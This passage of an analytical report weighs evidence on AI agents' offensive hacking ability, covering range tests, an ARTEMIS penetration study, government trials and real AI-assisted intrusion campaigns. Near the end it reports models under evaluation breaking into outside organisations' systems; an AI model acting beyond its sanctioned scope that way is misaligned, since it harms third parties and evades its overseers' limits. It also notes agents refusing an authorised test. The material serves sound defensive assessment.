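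The configuration error was in the equipment that connected the parts of the range, and it bypassed a whole layer of the defence that AISI wanted to test. Getting past the outer machines this way could still count as a fair win, because real networks have configuration errors too, and attackers hope to find routes that the designers overlooked. A company might make a mistake as serious as this one, but a single test can't show how many companies have.

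AISI also switched off a Windows feature that isolates sensitive parts of the system, including login secrets, because it didn't work well inside the range's virtual machines. This probably makes the network somewhat easier to attack. How much easier depends on whether the models' attack routes would have encountered the feature. In the *ExploitGym* experiment, ordinary software protections stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks, so the effect may not be small. Measuring it would require repeating the test with the feature on.

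The network's software was last updated before September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took place from 10 to 13 November. The result therefore overstates the danger to a company that installs updates within days, but not to one that is a few months behind. The agents also had no internet access, whereas a real attacker could have looked up flaws disclosed since September. The test may thus have understated what the model could do against an equally outdated network.

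Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Old systems would probably have made the attack easier, while greater size and real users could have helped or hindered it. AISI says that a network without cloud services is unusual today. The effect of leaving them out is harder to judge because it changes which skills the test measures. An agent that can take over the company's own servers might do better or worse against accounts that a cloud provider manages.

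The narrow objective makes the test easier than a complete attack. The agents could stop once they had the administrator's credential, while a spy would still have to find the valuable research, copy it out and perhaps stay hidden for months. Control of the research systems would make much of that work easier, so the agents had probably done a large part of what a theft requires. The test did not require them to keep their access, so they had done less of what long-term spying requires.

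A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results. This matters most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI notes might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't prove that it couldn't beat the network. The two Astra models already had a perfect success rate, but with more help they might have finished sooner or beaten a harder network. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", but that floor is for a test with the extra access and the missing protection.

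How much each of these effects matters depends on which attackers a claim is about, so the test can't be called too easy or too hard overall. The unintended access hardly weakens a claim about ransomware crews that buy access to a network, but it badly weakens one about attackers who start from the internet.

### What repetition proves

With a single success, a reader might wonder whether the model had been lucky. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule that out fairly well. The usual way to express the remaining uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. When every run succeeds, the lower end of the interval is the rate *p* at which twelve successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

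*p*^12 = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.735.

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is therefore probably between 74% and 100%. This assumes the runs were independent and the conditions stayed the same. The table applies the same exact method to AISI's other results.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
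| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's row leaves out the run that stopped partway through. Excluding it is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model. It also makes little difference, since counting the run as a failure would give 11 of 12 and an interval from about 62% to nearly 100%.

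These intervals apply only to this network. Running the test twelve times reduces the uncertainty from the model's varying behaviour, but no number of successful runs can correct for what the runs have in common, such as the configuration error or the disabled protection.

They also don't predict how the model would do on other networks. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra could always defeat half of all well-protected company networks and never the other half. A tester who picked one at random would have a 50% chance of seeing twelve successes in twelve runs, and might conclude that the model can defeat nearly all of them. For a claim about networks in general, the sample size is the number of networks AISI tested, which is one at this level of protection. Even if AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from all such networks, one success in one would give an interval of 2.5 to 100%. To reach a lower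 limit of 74%, the model would have to defeat twelve out of twelve different networks drawn that way, with one attempt at each.

Results seem to depend on the target, since Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened one. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because Irregular mostly tested individual products rather than whole networks. But it does make it risky to assume that a model that can attack one hardened target successfully will succeed against another.

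### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warns that it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards, Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework.

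The NCSC's judgement is careful and reasonable. A model that can take over a network built to good practice should usually be able to take over a similar network built to a lower standard. It is less certain that the model could take over real companies' networks, which have cloud services and users that Zero Energy lacks. The NCSC is also wise not to specify the proportion, since a test on one network can't establish it.

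The NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable. Zero Energy didn't test this, because it had no security team. If the NCSC is right, it matters how long the agents took. A team that investigated a serious alert within two hours would have had a chance to interrupt even the fastest run, but a team that waited until after the weekend would have been too late for the median run of either Astra model.

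The fact that the safeguards were disabled is only temporarily reassuring. AISI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the best models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so a comparable open model would arrive between March and May 2027. The NCSC says comparable ability will probably reach open models during 2027. The March-to-May estimate assumes that the gap for hacking is about the same as for other skills, and that developers of open models will not hold such a model back.

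The NCSC advises organisations to start with the systems they expose to the internet. They should disconnect those that don't need to be online, patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)" and watch them continuously for signs of a break-in. It then advises them to replace or remove old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also recommends passkeys, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents, and says that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

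Most of this advice is old, as the NCSC acknowledges, and Zero Energy isn't the best evidence for every part of it. The agents bypassed the outward-facing machines, so their success shows little about how well the internet-facing edge of a network would resist an attack. Records of real breaches, in which exploited flaws are now the most common way in, make a stronger case for protecting the edge. The test more directly supports the advice on detection and recovery, because it shows that good configuration and automated tools may not stop an attacker who can reach the inside of the network.

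### What the result supports

The results strongly support the claim that each Astra model can take over a small hardened network without human help, given only a goal and a connection to the inside of the network, when nobody responds to the attack. They also support the claim that the models can discover attack routes that no tester planted. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. This is true if a network with one protection turned off and no defenders counts as hardened.

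The low price is relevant too. A ransomware crew would pay $168 for a median run of the model, about a sixteenth of the average asking price that Rapid7 found for stolen access. The $168 doesn't include the cost of obtaining a model that will carry out the attack, or of the attempts that a real security team would stop.

The result doesn't show that the models can break into a hardened company from the internet, stay hidden from a security team, or cause lasting damage. Zorz notes that AISI also did not test uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled group might have taken over the same network without them, more slowly and at greater expense, but the test doesn't show how much slower that would have been.

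AISI's next version of Zero Energy will address the problem of access by testing two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the models succeed about equally often from both, the configuration error probably made little difference to the first result. If they succeed from inside but usually fail from outside, breaking in is the main obstacle, and the threat comes mainly from insiders and from attackers who can buy or steal access. The models might also do worse from the new foothold than they did in November, which would suggest the error gave them an advantage that an ordinary foothold doesn't.

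The comparison will work best if only the starting point changes. AISI would also have good reason to install newer updates and switch the missing protection back on. If it does, it should make those changes for both starts. It could then compare the two starts fairly, though it would be harder to tell why either result differed from November's.

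## Evidence from live networks and real attacks

Simulated networks mostly leave out the employees, outside suppliers and forgotten machines found in real ones, so a result from a simulation is only a prediction about real networks. Authorised tests on live systems and investigations of real attacks are two ways to check that prediction. The conditions of an authorised test are usually known, but the testers hold back to avoid doing damage. Real attackers don't limit themselves this way, but investigators have to reconstruct what the attackers knew, what access they had and how much of the work the AI did.

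### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the live computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were reachable only through the university's private connection. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, enforced strict patching and ran a firewall on each machine. It required more advanced monitoring only on systems it considered moderate or high risk.

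Participants received the address ranges, an account with a student's permissions and a machine to work from. They were told to work as they would for a client, prioritize serious flaws and avoid destructive actions. Each professional earned $2,000 for at least ten hours' work.

The researchers built a scaffold, ARTEMIS, for the study. A supervising model keeps a to-do list and hands tasks to any number of sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. A separate component tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work and starts a new session, so the agent can run for many hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours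 counted.

Every valid flaw earned points for its severity and for how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows some of the results.

| Rank | Participant | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
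| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

Second place is impressive, though the exact ranking depends on the scoring. Lin and colleagues chose to reward technical difficulty, whereas penetration testers normally look for the easiest flaws first. The winner, who had studied the network before the official start, found only one flaw rated critical. The second-placed version of ARTEMIS found five, more than all but one of the professionals. An intruder would care more about those five than about the winner's more elaborate finds. But all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw, so harming this network did not take an exceptional attacker.

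ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals did. The reviewers rejected seven of the 22 submissions from its two versions and two of the professionals' 71. In one case the agent mistook a redirect back to the login page for a successful login, an error that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

ARTEMIS's dependence on typed commands both helped and hurt it. Eight of the ten professionals found an unprotected remote console that gave them control of a Windows machine, but ARTEMIS struggled with the console's graphical interface, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an older server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open its outdated pages.

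### Similar puzzle scores, different results

GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a much simpler scaffold. The difference is about one puzzle, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Judged by Cybench alone, the choice of scaffold would have seemed unimportant.

The gap is smaller by other measures. GPT-5 made six valid findings in ARTEMIS and four in CyAgent, but two of the ARTEMIS findings were critical and none of the CyAgent ones were. Persistence probably explains part of the difference, since CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes. An agent that keeps searching after its first few finds benefits on a network of 8,000 machines, but not in a short puzzle.

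Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without any refusals, so the first two agents' lack of findings reflects how the models responded to each agent's scaffold and prompts rather than how well they can hack.

These results also suggest that puzzle scores can underestimate an agent. GPT-5 solved fewer than half of the Cybench tasks, yet in ARTEMIS it outscored five of the ten professionals on a real network. Most of the critical flaws there were much simpler than a competition puzzle, but they were hard to find among thousands of machines. Factory passwords were a common example.

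### The hint trials

The professionals found some flaws that ARTEMIS had missed. To test whether the agent could find them, the researchers chose four and ran the GPT-5 version again with hints at five levels of detail. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level. The table shows the levels at which it found each flaw.

| Flaw | High | Medium | Low | Information only | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
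| Mail server that let anyone send official-looking email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Web application that exposed its database | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Web page that stored malicious scripts | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unprotected remote console | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The agent found each flaw at least once, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them. When it failed, it had often submitted several other, minor flaws on the same machine, which suggests that it settled for whatever it found first. The 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4 did far better when given descriptions of the flaws, also suggests that recognising flaws is harder than exploiting them.

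The trials support the first half of the conclusion better than the second, because they recorded whether the agent found a flaw, not whether it could do anything harmful with it. The sample is also small. The agent succeeded in eight of 20 attempts, and because it had only one attempt at each hint level, chance could explain why a medium hint failed where a low one worked. The paper also reports the remote console results inconsistently. Its table lists successes with a medium hint and with only the machine's name, while its text lists successes with medium and high hints. The version that took second place never attempted the trials, so they don't show what limited it.

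The main study has more serious limitations. Ten people and one run of each agent are too few for reliable statistics. Participants had ten hours to work over at most four days, while a typical penetration test takes one to two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked. The ARTEMIS results are therefore good evidence that an agent with a student's account can find serious weaknesses in a large, reasonably maintained network, but almost no evidence about whether it would have been caught. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably find more.

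### The British government's trials

Defenders have since used stronger models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine British government organisations used frontier models to search their public source code. They spent £13,000 on tokens and made 407 findings, some of them critical, at about £32 each. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

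The models searched code rather than attacking running systems, so not all 407 findings would necessarily let an attacker in. The departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had other protections against them. But the code was public, so a real attacker could have had the same knowledge of the targets. In one case, the models found that an outsider could have run commands in the automated process behind an important digital service, and perhaps stolen the credentials it used.

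The centre warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily be good at finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. It found that how teams organised the work mattered more than which model they chose, which fits the ARTEMIS results. The models also produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. Criminals would have to do some of the same work, but they can simply try an attack and don't need to know how serious the flaw is or how to fix it.

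AISI attacked a copy of its own research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares the three methods it used. Asking a model to review the source code produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than labelled or not exploitable in practice. This method took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall.

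The other two methods, an autonomous agent and a researcher working with an agent, both found a real route to other users' data. The attack needed five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. This result resembles those on AISI's ranges more closely than the code searches do, because the agent had to combine several weaknesses in a system that wasn't built as a test.

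The platform's more advanced monitoring system detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. In a real attack, the outcome might have depended on how quickly someone acted on those alerts.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a draft report in which Cathedral says the agents needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents got in through weaknesses in business software made by other companies.

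Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including some business contact details and basic user account records. It said they had not reached source code, model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful attempt, and a fair account of the agents' speed would include the failed days.

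The two companies also disagree about what the result implies. Cathedral calls it a wake-up call for every American company, because ordinary office software left one of the most advanced of them exposed. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible, as good practice requires, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

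Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to present the episode in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has its reputation to protect. The most useful judgement comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, whom The Washington Post asked to review the report. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought Anthropic could have managed outside software better, though this is hard for every company.

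The intrusion is good evidence that an agent-assisted team can get into a well-resourced company from outside, a step that AISI's ranges have not yet tested properly. It is weaker evidence about what an agent can do alone, because neither side has published how much Cathedral's staff steered the agents or who thought of switching to the outside software.

It also shows why defence has to include a response. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. By then the agents had seen sensitive data. That might have been enough for a spy, but a ransomware gang would have needed more time.

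### Which targets fell to attackers

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is unusually informative because Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, tools and notes. The attacker had limited skills and used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the attack software. Amazon saw no sign that the campaign exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The devices' login pages were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords, with no second identity check.

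The attacker then used what the firewalls contained to enter the networks behind them. At several organisations, the attacker stole every credential stored on the main Windows network. The attacker also went after backups, a common preparation for ransomware. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network and working credentials, and asked for a plan to go further. A test that supplies a network map and a password would therefore realistically imitate this stage, even though the attacker had started from outside with neither.

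The attacker mostly failed against better-protected targets. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against patched services, closed connections and systems to which the planned exploits did not apply, and describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". After such failures, the attacker usually moved on to another target. Amazon concluded that the AI had increased the attacker's efficiency and scale rather than their skill.

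Agents were doing more of the work by the autumn. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, starting on 25 September. By mid-October they had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long and outlined some preferred tactics. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

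Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that it had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $50 per success. That figure includes the cost of failed attempts, as AISI and Irregular recommend when reporting cost per success. About one in twelve attempts had succeeded, though others may still have been under way, and that rate was good enough for a criminal who would accept any victim.

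The evidence shows less damage than the victims' names suggest. The victims include the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information, Cummins said it was looking into a site that a supplier ran for it, and Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Breaking into a company's website often gives an attacker only a foothold, and sometimes the attacker gets no further.

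Still, some of the intrusions took more than guessing a password. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems. They found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades' experience, was impressed. The attacker in Amazon's account could not adapt like this when a plan failed. The two campaigns used different tools against different targets, so comparing them doesn't show how fast attackers' abilities grew, but it would be unwise to assume that the targets that withstood attack in February would do so now.

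Spies have used similar methods. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers using Claude Code and DeepSeek stole employee data from a Thai government system and credentials from an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. They also attacked companies in Taiwan, including a chemical manufacturer, and financial firms on several continents. In the United States, they appeared to be still looking for targets. American targets may have been harder to breach, or the attackers may not have got to them yet.

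Other reports mostly describe the speed and volume of attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attack by one criminal's team of agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers attacks with CyberStrikeAI, one of the five agents that Yu and colleagues tested in the laboratory. State-affiliated groups in China have more than doubled their number of attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). If that is right, it is an example of volume uplift, which tests of an agent's skill don't measure.

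Some intrusions happened during AI companies' own tests, with no criminal behind them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. According to The Deep View, these models got in through weak passwords and exposed systems, much as the attacker in Amazon's account did.

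In most of these cases, the target had a poorly protected system exposed to the internet. Practice ranges often have the same weaknesses, so results from weakly defended ranges are more relevant to real attacks than critics sometimes acknowledge. The cases provide less evidence about hardened targets. Attackers who can choose their victims seldom spend long on a difficult one, so a network may have avoided a breach only because nobody tried very hard.

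### From a discovered flaw to widespread harm

A laboratory that has only found a flaw in widely used software is still several steps away from showing that the flaw could cause widespread harm. An attacker would have to write an exploit that works on many differently configured servers, reach those servers before their owners install the fix, and then do something damaging or profitable with the access. The attacker in Amazon's account knew about published flaws but often failed at the first step, because even with AI's help they couldn't build custom exploits or repair broken ones. A more capable agent might write the exploit itself, but it would still have to find unpatched servers.

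Defenders may have little time to install a fix, however. The Deep View cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that attackers target 88% of known flaws within two days. The figure doesn't measure how many systems those attacks reach, but an organisation that installs updates once a month may remain vulnerable for weeks after attacks begin.

### Do criminals need better methods?

In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Adrian Sanabria (2026), who writes about security for defenders, argues that an AI model's most advanced abilities may matter little to ordinary crime. Sanabria points out that criminals want easy money and won't do extra work unless they have to. Flaws that have been public for years still give them plenty of victims, so they have little reason to pay for AI to discover new ones. As of September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws.

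The attacker Amazon described got into 600 firewalls without exploiting any flaws in them, and gave up on targets that needed more effort. Even the state-backed spies in Anthropic's 2025 report relied mainly on standard tools. A demonstration in which a model finds a new flaw in a well-protected operating system may therefore be a poor guide to what most criminals will do next.

However, this argument depends on how much effort a method takes, and AI changes that. If an agent can find an obscure flaw overnight for $50, using the flaw becomes the easy option. Sanabria accepts this, and expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. The argument explains why criminals had not changed their methods by September, but they could still do so later.

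A benchmark from the consulting firm Booz Allen includes a test of whether a model can take over a typical Windows network. As Sanabria reads the results, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra did so reliably, and three other models did so occasionally, including GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Sanabria objected that the benchmark left out costs and apparently had no defenders, and suggested that even a five-figure cost might deter criminals.

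Later evidence has weakened the objection about cost. AISI's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fagerland estimated a cost of $50 per success against real websites. Neither amount would discourage a criminal who hopes to extort thousands. The objection about defenders still stands, because Zero Energy had no defenders and there is no public record of how closely the owners of the hacked websites were monitoring their sites.

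Three developments would count more clearly against Sanabria's view. The first is a rise in the share of criminal attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The second is criminals who keep attacking well-protected victims instead of moving on, because the agent's extra hours cost them almost nothing. The third is whole attacks carried out reliably by models that criminals can run themselves, without a provider who might notice and ban them. The website campaign comes close to the second, since its agents kept probing some sites for many hours, but it depended at least partly on a commercial product.

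None of this applies to a spy agency that needs one particular company's research and will pay for a new flaw if nothing else works. An agent's performance against hardened systems matters for that threat, even if no criminal ever uses the agent.

### What incident reports leave out

An attack enters the public record only if somebody detects it, recognises the role of AI and decides to publish. Each of these steps is more likely to exclude some kinds of attack than others.

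Careless attackers are more likely to be detected. Amazon found the firewall campaign because the attacker had left the files on an openly accessible server. Fagerland found the website campaign by scanning the internet for control panels that users of Cairn, an AI tool, had exposed by mistake. More skilled attackers seldom make such errors. If they also do better against hardened targets, the public record makes those targets look safer than they are. Victims also miss many intrusions. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered, two said they had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

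These accidental leaks include failures, which gives them one advantage over victims' reports. Companies rarely announce that an attack on them failed, so we can't tell from their reports how often attackers succeed. The Cairn panels listed the sites the agents had tried as well as those they had entered, and Amazon could read the attacker's own notes on what had gone wrong.

It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Amazon's investigators inferred it partly from the style of the attacker's code, where comments merely repeated function names. An attacker who tidied up the code, or whose model wrote better code, might pass for an unaided human. But counting every exposed panel as a criminal operation would exaggerate the problem, since Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) found that a considerable number seemed to belong to legitimate security testers.

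The publisher of an attack report usually has an interest in what it says. Security firms gain customers when threats look serious, while victims prefer to say that nothing important was lost. AI companies mainly see misuse of their own products, and they decide which cases to describe and in how much detail. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no records with these companies. The prominence of Claude Code in the known cases may therefore partly reflect how closely Anthropic and others look for its misuse, not only how much attackers prefer it.

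The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious uses of Cairn within weeks of starting to search, and some would probably have stayed unknown otherwise. A rise in reported AI attacks therefore doesn't by itself show that attacks are becoming more common, and a month with few reports doesn't show that attackers have stopped. The cases are most useful for showing what can happen under real conditions. One confirmed break-in by an agent with a short instruction and no inside help refutes the claim that such attacks work only in laboratories, even if the case is unrepresentative.
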